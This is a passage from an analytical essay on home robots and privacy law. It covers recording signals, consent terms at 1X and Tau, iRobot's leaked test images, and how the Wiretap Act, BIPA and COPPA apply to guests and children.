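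Calo recommends research on "visceral" notice, which informs people through what they sense and experience. One example is the artificial click of a phone camera. Both the photographer and the person in the picture can hear it, and neither has to read anything.

Calo also proposed that a website could display a pair of eyes above its privacy policy to remind visitors that someone will use their data. People become more inhibited in front of a human face, even one they know to be artificial. The law professor Paul Ohm praised the idea in a review for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work. A reader objected in the comments that people would soon stop noticing the eyes, and later added that a human presence would not fix a contract full of evasive words. Calo answered that in one study the effect of eyes was about as strong after nine weeks as after one, but agreed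 that the question needed more research.

A useful recording signal has to change when recording starts or stops, so eyes that are always there would be a poor signal on a robot. They can remind people that the robot might be recording, but they can't show whether it is recording now. They may also make people feel watched when every sensor is off, which is the loss of solitude that Calo warns about.

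Several kinds of signal could do this, with different weaknesses:

| Signal | Whom it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Anyone who can see the robot | People have to trust the maker to connect it to the sensor |
| Sound | People who cannot see the robot, for instance because it is under a sofa | Tiresome if the robot records often |
| Gesture | Anyone watching the robot | People may not know what it means |
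| Sign at an entrance | People who have not yet come within range | Does not show when the robot is recording, and a sidewalk has no entrance |
| Shutter over the lens | Anyone who can see the lens | Stops a robot that steers by camera, and does nothing about the microphone |

Proia and colleagues describe an industry code for shops that track customers' phones, which calls for signs telling customers about the tracking. Shops and hotels that use robots could likewise post signs about what the robots record.

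### How people rate recording signals

Windl, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) collected and compared many of these signals in *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots*. They first asked whether movement makes people more worried, which the interviews by Bell and colleagues had left open. Ninety people read descriptions of twelve imaginary home assistants that differed only in how freely they could move and how much they could do. Concern rose at each step from a stationary device to one that could reach every floor, and also as the device became more able to handle objects. Movement had the larger effect. People often commented that they could control what a stationary device saw by choosing where to put it.

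The researchers then held three focus groups with a total of 22 people. Participants looked at pictures and videos of home robots and discussed two situations in which they might want privacy. In one, a person at the kitchen table went through medical files with a doctor, and in the other someone complained about their day while getting ready in the bathroom. Working in pairs, the participants sketched ways for a robot to show that its camera, microphone or internet connection was off.

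The study produced 86 ideas, which the researchers divided into two groups. Thirty-three physically stopped the robot from sensing or connecting, for example by covering the lens, unplugging the microphone or shutting the robot in a soundproof box. The other 53 only informed people, for example with a light, a spoken message or a gesture. Participants pointed out that a light requires trust in the company, while a physical barrier works even if the company is dishonest. They also saw that many of the interventions were impractical while the robot was doing a job.

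Finally, 1,720 people rated the ideas online, about twenty per idea. Each person read a one-sentence description of one idea and scored it on a 100-point scale for privacy, trust, how noticeable and understandable it was, and several other qualities. Eight of the ten best ideas were interventions, including a cover over the camera, a detachable microphone and a return to the docking station. The other two were hand gestures, including one in which the robot crossed its arms to show that it was offline. People gave low scores to a robot that covered its ears or parked against a pillow, presumably because they doubted that either would stop a microphone. A robot that destroyed itself scored well for privacy, but people found it by far the most disturbing.

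The ranking is rough because 80 of the 86 ideas received broadly similar scores, and people often disagreed widely about the same idea. Windl and colleagues acknowledge that people might react differently to a real robot and recommend testing with prototypes. They also did not consider how easy each idea would be to build.

The survey's wording also limits its findings, because every description included the signal's meaning, for example that the robot crossed its arms to show that it was offline. People could therefore rate a gesture as easy to understand without interpreting it. A guest who sees a robot cross its arms might think it is waiting or annoyed. The survey also covered only signals that a sensor or connection was off, and it measured how reassured people felt. But a guest walking into the kitchen has more need to know that the camera is on.

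False reassurance can even be harmful. Windl and colleagues cite interviews in which people assumed that a humanoid's camera worked like human eyes and could not see behind the robot. A robot that closed its "eyes" while another camera kept running would mislead people who believe this. A lens cover is safer, but only if every camera has one.

### Knowing about a recording and being able to stop it

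If a robot steers by camera, a light that accurately shows when the camera is on will stay lit for as long as the robot moves, and people will learn to ignore it. The light would be more informative if it distinguished pictures that the robot uses for steering and then discards from pictures that it saves or sends to someone. A different colour when a remote operator is watching would also help. Present technology can do all of this, but people would have to learn the colours, and the company would have to decide which differences matter most.

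A good signal makes people aware of a recording while they can still stop talking, leave the room or ask the owner to turn the robot off. This is an improvement over a policy on a website, particularly for boundary management. In the interviews that revealed the mistake about the humanoid's camera, people said they did not mind the robot recording their interactions with it as long as they knew, and that they wanted to be told about accidental recordings.

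But a light cannot show what happens to the recording next. In the first survey by Windl and colleagues, people's most common concern, apart from what the assistant could do physically, was its internet connection, which they feared would pass their data to the manufacturer or to others. A signal can show that the robot is online, but it takes words to explain who receives the pictures, how long they keep them and whether engineers will use them to train the next model. Text is therefore still useful, even if mainly regulators and journalists read it.

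Knowing that a robot is recording also doesn't give anyone the power to refuse. Someone who sees the light come on in their own kitchen can switch the robot off, but may lose the help they bought it for. A cleaner working there may have to choose between being recorded and losing the job. Proia and colleagues describe an arrangement that would give owners more choice, based on the FTC's advice that companies can sometimes ask for consent after collecting data if they wait before using it. The robot would use whatever information it needed to finish its errand, and the company would not use that information for anything else until the owner had decided. This would work well for the owner's floor plan but less well for a recording of a dinner party, because the host would be deciding for the guests.

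## What a buyer agrees to when bringing a robot home

Notice and consent is easiest to apply to the buyer, who chooses the robot, accepts its terms, can switch it off, and may have weeks to read about it before it arrives. If notice and consent does not produce meaningful agreement from buyers, it is unlikely to work for the other people a robot records.

### Four permissions in one purchase

A buyer who accepts a robot's terms may be agreeing to four different things: that the robot will sense its surroundings to work, that the company will store some of the recordings on its servers, that remote operators will see the home through the robot's sensors, and that the company will reuse the recordings to train AI models.

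Every robot has to sense, but many could do their work without the other three, and a company could ask the owner about each separately. *Data protection and Physical AI*, by the law firm CMS, similarly distinguishes what a robot must perceive to do a job from what engineers record to teach it new ones. An owner's agreement to any of these uses means more if the company has described the use, the owner can refuse it without refusing the others, and the robot still works after a refusal.

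Ordinary robot vacuums can do fairly well on this test. SharkNinja's *Connected Devices Privacy Notice* lists types of data with the reasons for collecting them, and it covers the lidar map that lets owners set no-go zones. According to the Mozilla Foundation's buyer's guide *iRobot Roombas*, iRobot collected floor plans and the positions of objects from its customers, but took images from inside their homes only if they chose to share them. The vacuum still worked for owners who kept their images private.

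### What state statutes count as consent

State legislatures have adopted a demanding definition of consent. Virginia's consumer privacy statute, which many later ones follow, defines it as a clear affirmative act showing agreement that is "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous". Connecticut and California add that accepting broad terms of use does not count if the document mixes data practices with unrelated matters, and neither does agreement that a company obtains through manipulative screen design. By this standard, a buyer who ticks one box to accept a document about warranties, payment and video recording has not consented to the recording.

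But the definition matters only where a statute requires consent. For ordinary personal data, most statutes only let people opt out of certain uses, and training a company's own AI models usually isn't one of them. A robot maker that has disclosed training as a purpose can generally train on the data without asking, unless the data is sensitive.

Virginia's list of sensitive data includes data revealing a person's race, religion, health diagnosis, sexual orientation or immigration status. It also includes precise location, data collected from a known child, and biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. Virginia follows the usual opt-in rule for such data, but Utah and Iowa only let people opt out, and California lets them limit certain uses.

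It is unclear how far this list covers video of a living room. Virginia excludes photographs and video from its definition of biometric data, and Connecticut counts data drawn from them only if a company generates it to identify a specific person. Filming a face therefore does not by itself trigger the biometric rule in either state. But the same video may show a crucifix on the wall or insulin in the fridge, which arguably reveals religion or health. If that is enough, a company needs opt-in consent for almost every home its robot enters. It will rarely need consent if the rule applies only when the company sets out to learn the person's religion or health. California leans towards this narrower view, since its right to limit does not cover sensitive information that a business collects without aiming to infer anything about the person.

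### 1X's NEO

NEO is a five-and-a-half-foot humanoid robot from the California company 1X. The company opened pre-orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month, and *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) promised that the first robots would reach American homes in 2026. On 3 November 2026, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming". *1X*, an investor's profile from Contrary Research, reports that initial consumer deployments have begun, but even so, few buyers can have lived with one.

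Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), customers who pre-order the company's walking robot declare that they have read its privacy policy and consent to it. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before pre-orders opened, is a website policy that covers contact details, payment, cookies and job applications. It does not mention the robot or its cameras, nor does it mention microphones, floor maps, remote operators or AI training.

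1X will present separate Terms of Sale at the time of purchase. Customers can reclaim their deposit until 14 days after 1X invites them to buy, so those who read the terms promptly can still cancel. Until 1X presents those terms, customers have to rely on interviews, launch material and an FAQ to work out what the robot will do with their data.

If NEO does not know how to do a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely. The employee wears a virtual reality headset and sees the home through the robot. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the employee can also hear through it. *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) reports that the employee cannot take over without the owner's approval, that owners can mark no-go zones, and that 1X can blur people in the picture. Rings at the robot's ears change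 colour while an employee is operating it.

An owner who approves one session, for one chore, in certain rooms, has agreed to something far more specific than a privacy policy. But an owner who refuses may be left with a robot that can do little. Around the time of the launch, according to BGR, NEO could manage only the most basic tasks alone, such as opening a door, and probably could not do anything that took more than 30 seconds. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, admitted that human operators would do most of the work at first, The Jerusalem Post reports. The robot has probably improved since, but OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that 1X has not specified which functions will be autonomous at launch. Buyers can refuse a remote operator, but they cannot tell beforehand how much a $20,000 robot will do without one. They should give up less by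 refusing as the software improves, so the earliest buyers have the least real choice.

1X has been less consistent about training. It says in its FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, that it uses data from NEO's tasks to train the robot, does not sell this data, and lets owners opt out. Børnich told the *Wall Street Journal* that people who buy NEO are "OK with that social contract", because the company cannot improve the product without their data. Both statements can be true if 1X trains on owners' data by default and a setting turns this off. However, leaving a default in place without noticing it is not a clear affirmative act, so it would not count as consent in a state that requires opt-in for that data.

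### Tau's cleaning service

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sends its humanoids to clean people's homes for $30 an hour rather than selling them. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes the pilot as open to 1,000 households. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that the service was still limited to selected applicants on 3 December 2026. Tau has published much more about what its robots record than 1X has. The table draws on KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (2026) and The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026).

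| Permission | What Tau tells customers | Whether they can refuse it alone | What they get if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Cameras on the head and both wrists film the whole visit; the microphones are off | By room only; the robot stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer adds them | A clean of the other rooms |
| Storage | Tau keeps video indefinitely, and records of each job for seven years | They can ask Tau to delete the video afterwards | The clean they have already had |
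| Remote operator | A trained person steers the robot and watches the live picture | No | No service |
| Training | Tau's models learn from the footage as recorded, with faces unblurred | Not in advance | No service |

Tau is unusually frank about this. It tells customers that a person is controlling the robot, so they aren't deceived by a hidden operator, and that the video is the training data itself, "not a byproduct of the cleaning." It also promises not to sell personal information or use facial recognition software. A customer who reads Tau's website will understand the arrangement better than any NEO buyer can from 1X's policy.

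Even customers who understand the terms cannot change them. They must give Tau a perpetual, worldwide licence to the footage, which continues after they close their account. The live video goes only to the operator's station in Tau's building, but supervisors, engineers and outside contractors may see stored video, and Tau allows remote access to it. Anyone at home can stop the visit, though the customer then loses the $30 unless Tau decides to refund it.

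A customer who uses the right to deletion and asks Tau to delete the video immediately after the visit may have their home cleaned without helping to train any model. If Tau has already used the video, it will not use it again, but it cannot "un-train" the model. The customer has no way of knowing how soon Tau will use the video. Proia and colleagues suggested that home robot companies instead wait, by default, for the owner's decision before reusing data from an errand.

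California's privacy statute may not apply to Tau. It generally covers businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, those that buy, sell or share data on at least 100,000 people or households, and those that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data. *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Tau hopes to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027, which at $30 each would bring in about $1.6 million a year. 1X would pass the revenue threshold by selling about 1,330 robots in a year. If the statute doesn't apply, Tau's customers depend mainly on the company's own promises, which the FTC can enforce under Section 5.

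### The pictures from iRobot's test homes

In the best-known failure of consent involving home robots, the people affected had signed far more than a buyer does. Between 2019 and 2022, iRobot lent development versions of its vacuums to volunteers and employees, and used pictures from their homes to train its software to recognise objects. The company sent about two million images to Scale AI, a firm that hires contractors to label data, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022).

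In one 2020 project, workers in Venezuela labelled household objects in pictures, some of which showed people's faces. Some of the workers posted screenshots to private groups on Facebook and Discord. Journalists at *MIT Technology Review* obtained fifteen of these images, including one of a child and one of a woman sitting on the toilet. Eileen Guo, who reported the story, said in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* that the workers wanted help identifying unfamiliar objects in foreign homes and had not set out to violate anyone's privacy.

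iRobot replied that none of the pictures came from customers. They came from development robots, and the people in those homes had signed written agreements and received machines with a sticker warning of video recording. The company had also encouraged them to remove anything sensitive from the robot's path, including children. Colin Angle, then its chief executive, defended the collection as necessary for making robots smarter. iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI and notified the people in the fifteen images. It did not answer when the journalists asked whether it would notify other testers.

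Nearly a dozen testers then came forward, and MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) compares their accounts with the documents they had signed. The main agreement was fairly short, at about 1,300 words. In it, testers acknowledged that iRobot might use text, video, images or audio for purposes that included market research, trade presentations and "machine learning and object detection". None of the agreements the testers supplied explicitly mentioned that other people would look at the images. An iRobot spokesman replied that tests involving labelled images had their own terms. He doubted that these testers had taken part in the project concerned, but did not dispute that the main agreement was genuine.

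The testers were keener and better informed than most consumers, but they disagreed about what they had accepted. Igor, who worked in IT for a bank, knew that people would tag the videos and thought iRobot had disclosed this responsibly. Greg, an engineer who had tested over 50 products, expected people to review only the cases that software could not handle. Another tester assumed that iRobot recorded video only to check for faults. A fourth, B, had glanced at the agreement and taken it for boilerplate.

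The pictures show how training can bring in extra viewers. People often have to label recordings before software can learn from them, so an owner who agrees to training may also be letting strangers look at the recordings, perhaps without realizing it. Tau also uses a labelling contractor, which has view-only access. A company that asks about remote operators and training as if only remote operators could see inside the home would leave its customers thinking that training involves only software.

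Better consent might not have prevented the leak. iRobot had promised to vet its contractors and bind them to confidentiality, but workers posted the images anyway. Igor had no complaint about the disclosure, but he objected that a contractor had been able to export the pictures. His complaint was about security, and rewording a consent form would not have resolved it. The agreement did let iRobot answer a question about what happened to the images by saying it had permission to collect them. Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a manufacturer that controls the data cannot pass all responsibility for it to the person who let the robot in.

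The agreements might not satisfy today's state definition of consent. The testers signed documents that were mostly about data, which is better than ticking a box beside general terms. But the form listed machine learning alongside market research and trade presentations, which is not very specific, and testers who did not expect strangers to look at their pictures were poorly informed. iRobot's position would be much stronger if its separate terms for labelling projects named human labellers.

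### Changes after purchase

A buyer consents on a particular day, but the robot may work for years. Jang and colleagues advertised that NEO "grows in abilities with every software update". Those updates improve the product, but they also mean that the buyer agrees to abilities the robot does not have yet. In January 2026, 1X announced an update that put images from NEO's existing cameras to a new use. NEO can generate a visual prediction of what it might do next from those images and turn the prediction into movement (AAP, *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*).

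1X reserves the right to change its privacy policy at any time. For material changes, it will update the date and post the new version on its website, or do whatever else the law requires. Many state statutes require new consent before a company uses data for a purpose incompatible with those it disclosed. The FTC has also objected to retroactive changes. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, a seller of reading lessons, for renting out customers' information after rewriting a policy in which the company had promised not to. These rules protect buyers whose original terms were narrow, but if those terms already allowed the company to "improve and develop" its services, a new use may need no new permission.

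Refusing new terms is also harder for a robot's owner than for a website's user, who can close the page. Someone who has paid $20,000 may have to choose between accepting the change and owning a machine that stops improving or working properly. A customer who subscribes to NEO monthly can cancel instead, although 1X may require a minimum number of months.

The company can also change hands. Amazon agreed to buy iRobot in 2022, and Mozilla Foundation warned that Amazon could use Roomba owners' floor plans and other data to learn more about them and sell them things. The deal collapsed in January 2024. iRobot filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in December 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025, *'It's a cage match'*) and has since announced its acquisition by Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that had been building its vacuums. Someone who bought a Roomba in 2021, when iRobot was an independent American company,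 could not have learned from anything they agreed to then who would own it five years later.

Bankruptcy law offers some protection, but a company can avoid it by how it words its privacy policy. If a bankrupt company promised customers not to transfer their personal data, any sale of that data must follow the promise or go before a court, with an ombudsman to advise on privacy. Congress added this rule after Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried to sell its customer list in 2000. The rule doesn't apply to a company that made no such promise, and 1X tells customers that it may sell or transfer their information in a merger or bankruptcy. When a buyer takes over the whole company, as Picea did with iRobot, the data need not be transferred. iRobot must still keep its promises, but Picea now decides how iRobot uses the data within those limits.

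### Whether buyers knowingly trade data for service

Robot companies can answer much of this criticism by saying that their customers are adults who want a clean house, know that a robot has cameras, and think the exchange worthwhile. Angle made an early version of this argument in a Reuters report that a reader quoted on MacRumors (2017). He promised not to sell customers' data without permission and expected most customers to give permission in return for smart-home functions. Børnich's "social contract" is the same idea. Tau is the most open about the exchange and tells customers that recording is the reason for the price.

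Buyers can have good reasons to accept video recording in exchange for cleaning. People who hire a human cleaner also let a stranger see their unmade beds and medicine bottles, and few people think the law should stop them. Someone who cannot vacuum because of a bad back may reasonably care more about having a clean floor than about a video of it. Tau's customers also have alternatives, since San Francisco has plenty of human cleaners. A rule against this exchange would take away a choice that some of them have made knowingly.

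The word "trade" fits poorly, because in an ordinary trade both sides know what they are giving up and roughly what it is worth. Tau doesn't offer an unrecorded clean at a higher price, so customers can't tell how much the recording lowers what they pay. According to The Gadgeteer, another company, Gatsby, charged $150 for a visit by a humanoid working autonomously, but the two services differ in too many ways for the price gap to show what the video is worth. California requires businesses covered by its statute to estimate the value of people's data when they offer a better price in return for it. Tau is probably too small to be covered, and a company with only one price could argue that it offers no discount.

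iRobot's testers make a harder case for the sceptic, because some of them did see it as a bargain. B admitted that he "just wanted a free product" and had assumed the company could do what it liked with the recordings. But iRobot did not let testers keep the vacuums, and B received a $30 gift card for data collected daily over three months, or about 33 cents a day. He still expected a company that had sworn him to secrecy to protect his pictures. He had accepted a vague risk in return for a small reward, and when the actual risk became clear he thought he had made a bad deal.

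Opinion about NEO is similarly mixed. TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot that people can control remotely and that learns from data in the home. Of the 870 who answered, 48 were happy to have NEO train in their homes and 340 called the idea awful and a breach of privacy. The largest group, 409, were unsure about the data but thought a housekeeping robot would be "awesome". The poll was informal and self-selected, and few if any respondents had used the robot. Still, separate choices would matter to buyers who want the robot but have doubts about the data.

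1X's opt-out is the strongest evidence that the trade is avoidable. If owners can refuse training and keep the robot, the company does not need every buyer's data to sell the product, despite what its chief executive told the *Wall Street Journal*. Tau could test this by charging more for a cleaning visit and deleting the video afterward. Some customers would still choose the $30 version, and their consent would mean more because they had turned down an alternative. But it would not cover a flatmate who walked through the kitchen while the robot was filming.

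## Guests, children and passers-by who never agreed

A contract normally binds only the people who make it. When a host accepts a robot company's terms, the company can enforce them against the host, but a guest who has never seen the terms has not agreed to them. However, one adult can authorise another to agree for them, a parent can agree for a young child, and a court may infer consent from what someone knew and did.

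The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, in its *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), applied some of these exceptions to people who live with Amazon's Alexa. Some plaintiffs in Garner v. Amazon had registered an Alexa device, while others lived with someone who had. Amazon argued that whoever registered the device had also accepted its terms for "all other persons who use Alexa under your account". Judge Robert Lasnik disagreed because someone who uses an appliance that another person bought does not necessarily know about the contract behind it.

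Michael McNealy still lost, because his wife had acted as his agent. They had bought their first device together, he let her use his name for anything electronic, and he asked her to set up particular functions. Lorlie Tesoriero's husband, by contrast, seems to have bought and set up their device without involving her. Amazon relied on her remark that she left technical things to him, but she was explaining who had opened the box, and Judge Lasnik would not treat the remark as proof that her husband could accept terms for her. A dinner invitation surely doesn't let a host accept terms for a guest either.

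### A recorded dinner under wiretap law

Suppose a humanoid robot serves dinner at its owner's home to two guests and the eight-year-old daughter of one of them. It records video and sound all evening and sends both to its maker. The host has accepted the maker's terms, but nobody tells the guests that the robot is recording or sending anything.

The federal Wiretap Act bans intentionally intercepting a spoken conversation if the speakers justifiably expect that nobody is doing so. One party's prior consent makes the interception lawful, unless its purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The host's consent therefore probably covers everything people say to the host. But if the host leaves the room and the guests talk among themselves, no party to that conversation has consented. The Act doesn't cover silent video because it captures no words, so Tau's cleaning robots, which keep their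 microphones off, avoid the problem.

The robot's maker may also be a party to some of the conversation. Lasnik had already held that Amazon is a party to the commands people give Alexa, so it does not break federal law by recording them. A guest who asks the robot for the salt is in the same position, but the maker is not a party to what guests say to each other.

The remaining claims in Garner concern conversations of that second sort, which Alexa recorded after "false wakes", when its software mistook some other sound for the wake word. An Alexa device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether it has heard the word and gets roughly one in a million of those decisions wrong, or two or three a month. Amazon argued that these recordings are accidental and that the statute covers only intentional interception. Lasnik left the issue for trial, noting that Amazon sold the devices knowing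 that about 1% of their recordings would be false wakes. A company whose robot records continuously by design could hardly call the recordings accidental. It could instead argue that the person who accepted the terms was also a party to the conversation, a defence Amazon did not raise against the federal claims at this stage.

Illinois and California go further than federal law by generally requiring everyone's consent to record a private conversation. Illinois's eavesdropping statute applies only to surreptitious recording, meaning recording by stealth, deception or concealment. California's covers only confidential conversations, which excludes those where the speakers should reasonably expect someone to overhear or record them. It lets a victim claim $5,000 per violation. Under either statute, much depends on what the guests could tell by looking at the robot. They knew it was in the room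 and could guess that it had cameras, but they may not have realized that it was saving their conversation and sending it to a company.

Guests could sue either the host who let the robot record or the robot's maker. The maker might reply that it only supplied the host's recording equipment. Federal judges in California disagree about when that argument works for companies that capture conversations on a customer's behalf. In Javier v. Assurance IQ (2023), the judge asked whether the company was capable of using the recordings for its own purposes. A robot maker clearly has that capability if it trains its models on what its robots record.

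A court can also treat a person's knowledge of recording as consent. Amazon had not shown that Tesoriero knew about false wakes before she sued in 2021. She knew about them after that, and Lasnik held that she had impliedly consented to any later recordings because she kept living with the device and using it. A company that tells people clearly what its robot records may therefore leave them with fewer claims. This seems fair to a guest, who can leave, but less fair to someone like Tesoriero, who lives where the device is.

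Even good claims can be hard to bring. MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025) reports that the unregistered plaintiffs could not sue as a class because they had no way to work out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person. Three of them, in Washington, Florida and Maryland, are left to pursue their own cases. The registered users lost their wiretap claims in 2022 because they had consented, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit's Registered User Wiretap Claims Axed* (2022). They lost their consumer protection claim in March 2026, partly because none could show they had read the disclosures they called misleading. They have asked Judge Lasnik to reinstate it, and Amazon opposed this in May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

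Settlements can leave out visitors too. In a settlement made public in January 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million over accidental Siri recordings. Only owners and buyers of Apple devices could claim, which excluded anyone without one who had been recorded by a friend's iPhone.

### Face and voice scans in Illinois

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) is the strictest of the statutes that might apply to the dinner. Before collecting a biometric identifier, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and must get a written release, which can be signed electronically. A legally authorised representative can sign for someone else, so the girl's mother could sign for her, but the host could not sign for any of the guests.

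BIPA covers scans of face geometry and voiceprints but excludes photographs, so ordinary video of people eating probably does not violate it. That changes if the robot's software measures the guests' faces or analyses their voices to tell them apart. Telling people apart is useful in a household robot, for example to give each person the right medicine.

Alexa users are suing Amazon over its Voice ID feature, even though they enrolled willingly by reading out phrases so that the device could learn their voices. The prompts asked them to authorise the creation and storage of a "Voice ID", but the plaintiffs say this did not satisfy BIPA because Amazon never told them that it was making a voiceprint or any other biometric identifier. In November 2025 a federal court in Illinois let the case proceed for a class of about 1.18 million people, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly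 Wire* (2025). At $1,000 each, damages would come to about $1.18 billion. The firm's lawyers expect Amazon to argue that a Voice ID is not a voiceprint. A robot's maker would have a weaker defence if the robot learned to recognise a host's regular visitors, because they would not have enrolled in anything.

Renting the technology from another company does not remove the duty. Loevy's *Rogers v Amazon Complaint* (2026), filed for plaintiffs in a separate voiceprint case, points out that Amazon's terms for its biometric cloud services name BIPA and require business customers to comply with it.

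BIPA lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or for their actual losses if those are higher. Each scan could once count as a separate violation, which might have bankrupted the maker of a robot that scans faces several times a second. A 2024 amendment allows a person only one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that in Clay v. Union Pacific, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and neighbouring states, applied this limit to cases already pending. If the robot's maker negligently scanned the faces and voices of the two guests and the child, and a court counted face and voice separately, the three could recover a total of $6,000 for the collection,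 or $30,000 if the maker had been reckless. Passing the scans to a contractor would be a further violation.

Where the scans are stored may matter more than how many there are. FindLaw's *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* reproduces an August 2026 decision about a photo app that measures every face in a user's pictures and groups pictures of the same person. The Seventh Circuit held that a company "collects" face data only if it gains some control over it. The plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the face templates left their phones or that Samsung could access, change or use them. The judges compared Samsung to a company that sells a camera lucida, a prism used for tracing, and has no control over the portraits its customers draw. The ruling expressly applied to pictures of friends, family and passers-by.

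A maker that keeps face recognition entirely on the robot therefore has a strong defence against claims by guests. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) warns that companies will probably need a different defence if their servers receive the data or they retain access to it. That may well include a robot company that lets remote operators see through the cameras or downloads recordings for training. Guests could also argue that a phone's owner chooses whom to photograph, whereas the robot films whoever comes in.

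If the maker is not collecting the templates, perhaps the host is. BIPA applies to "any individual" as well as to companies, and the Seventh Circuit also relied on an Illinois appeals court's reasoning that Apple's customers, not Apple, use its devices to capture biometric data. Those customers were scanning their own faces and fingers, but taken literally, the same reasoning would require a host to get signed consent from guests before the robot scans their faces. Judges will probably resist that result, especially as the Seventh Circuit thought that templates on a personal phone were far from the main problem BIPA was meant to address. Nobody would then be liable for a face template stored on the robot without the guest's knowledge.

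Makers might also argue that the alleged conduct took place outside Illinois. In May 2026 another federal appeals court rejected BIPA claims by Illinois callers against Amazon's cloud business on that ground (Mealey's, *3rd Circuit Panel Affirms Dismissal Of BIPA Voiceprint Class Action*, 2026). A robot maker that analyses faces on servers in Oregon could try the same argument, although its camera would have been in a dining room in Chicago.

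### The same dinner in California

California has no equivalent of BIPA. Under its consumer privacy statute, guests who live in the state can ask what information the maker holds about them, have it deleted, and stop the maker from selling it, provided the maker is large enough to be covered. They cannot require the maker to ask before filming them, and they can sue only over certain data breaches. The statute regulates businesses, so the host has no duties to them under it.

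These rights are awkward for a guest to use. The maker has to verify that a request comes from the person concerned, but it has no account for the guest and may not know the guest's name. It could search the host's recordings for the guest's face, but that would create the kind of biometric data a privacy-conscious guest least wants it to have. In practice, the guest would have to ask the host to find and delete the recordings of the visit.

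Illinois, by contrast, lets guests sue over a scan of their faces, but it has no general consumer privacy statute that would entitle them to have the video deleted.

### The child at the table

The federal children's privacy rule, COPPA, applies in both states. The eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* (2013) protects children under 13 and counts any video or audio file containing a child's image or voice as personal information. Amendments in the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) added biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints, facial templates and gait patterns, and gave most companies until 22 April 2026 to comply. A company must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting any of this information. It needs separate consent to disclose it to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service.

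The girl's mother is sitting at the table and could give that consent, but COPPA may not require the maker to ask her. It applies to online services aimed at children and to services whose operators actually know they are collecting information from a child. A humanoid sold to adults for housework is probably not aimed at children. The maker might know about the girl if a remote operator saw her, or if the robot's software labelled her as a child so that it could move more carefully around her. Companies therefore have an unfortunate incentive not to find out whether a child is present.

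It is also unclear whether COPPA covers a child who isn't using the robot. The law defines an operator as someone who collects information about an online service's users or visitors. A girl who asks the robot for a story is using it, but a girl eating dinner nearby may not be.

Under COPPA's exception for voice requests, a company can record a child's request without a parent's consent if it collects no other personal information and deletes the recording as soon as it has responded. This suits a smart speaker better than a robot that also films the child. An industry commenter on the FTC's proposed amendments asked for another exception to let services estimate visitors' ages from photographs, but the FTC said it had never intended to create one. A service partly aimed at children therefore cannot photograph every visitor to find out which ones need a parent's consent.

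Regulators have applied COPPA to one robot maker. Apitor, a Chinese company, sells programmable robot toys for children aged 6 to 14, according to Perkins Coie's *Minor Coordinates, Major Concerns*. In September 2025 the government alleged that the app controlling the toys contained another company's software, which collected children's precise locations without parental consent. The FTC noted that Apitor had claimed in its privacy policies to comply with COPPA. Under the order described in the Justice Department's *Stipulated Court Order Resolves Allegations that Chinese Toy Maker Apitor Technology Co* (2025), Apitor must notify parents, obtain their consent and delete the data it collected without consent. The court imposed a $500,000 penalty but suspended it because Apitor could not pay.

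Amazon had already agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million over government allegations that it kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and did not fully delete them when parents asked, in a case that Loevy also cites. In both cases, the companies expected children to use their products. The location data in Apitor's case also came from the app, not the robots' sensors. Neither case settles whether COPPA protects a visiting child whom a robot happens to film. The child's mother could not sue under COPPA to test this, because only the FTC and other government authorities can enforce it.

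### Who is liable for the dinner

The table shows who might be liable, leaving aside the privacy torts. "Maker" assumes a company large enough for California's consumer statute to apply.

| What the robot does | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Records the guests talking to the host | Host or maker, if the recording was surreptitious | Host or maker, if the conversation was confidential |
| Records the guests while the host is away | The same, and possibly the maker under federal law | The same, and possibly the maker under federal law |
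| Films the adults without sound or face scans | Nobody | Nobody for filming; the maker must answer requests to delete |
| Makes face templates that the maker can use | Maker, unless it has written releases | Nobody for making them; the maker must answer requests to delete or limit their use |
| Makes face templates that never leave the robot | In theory the host, but probably nobody | Nobody |
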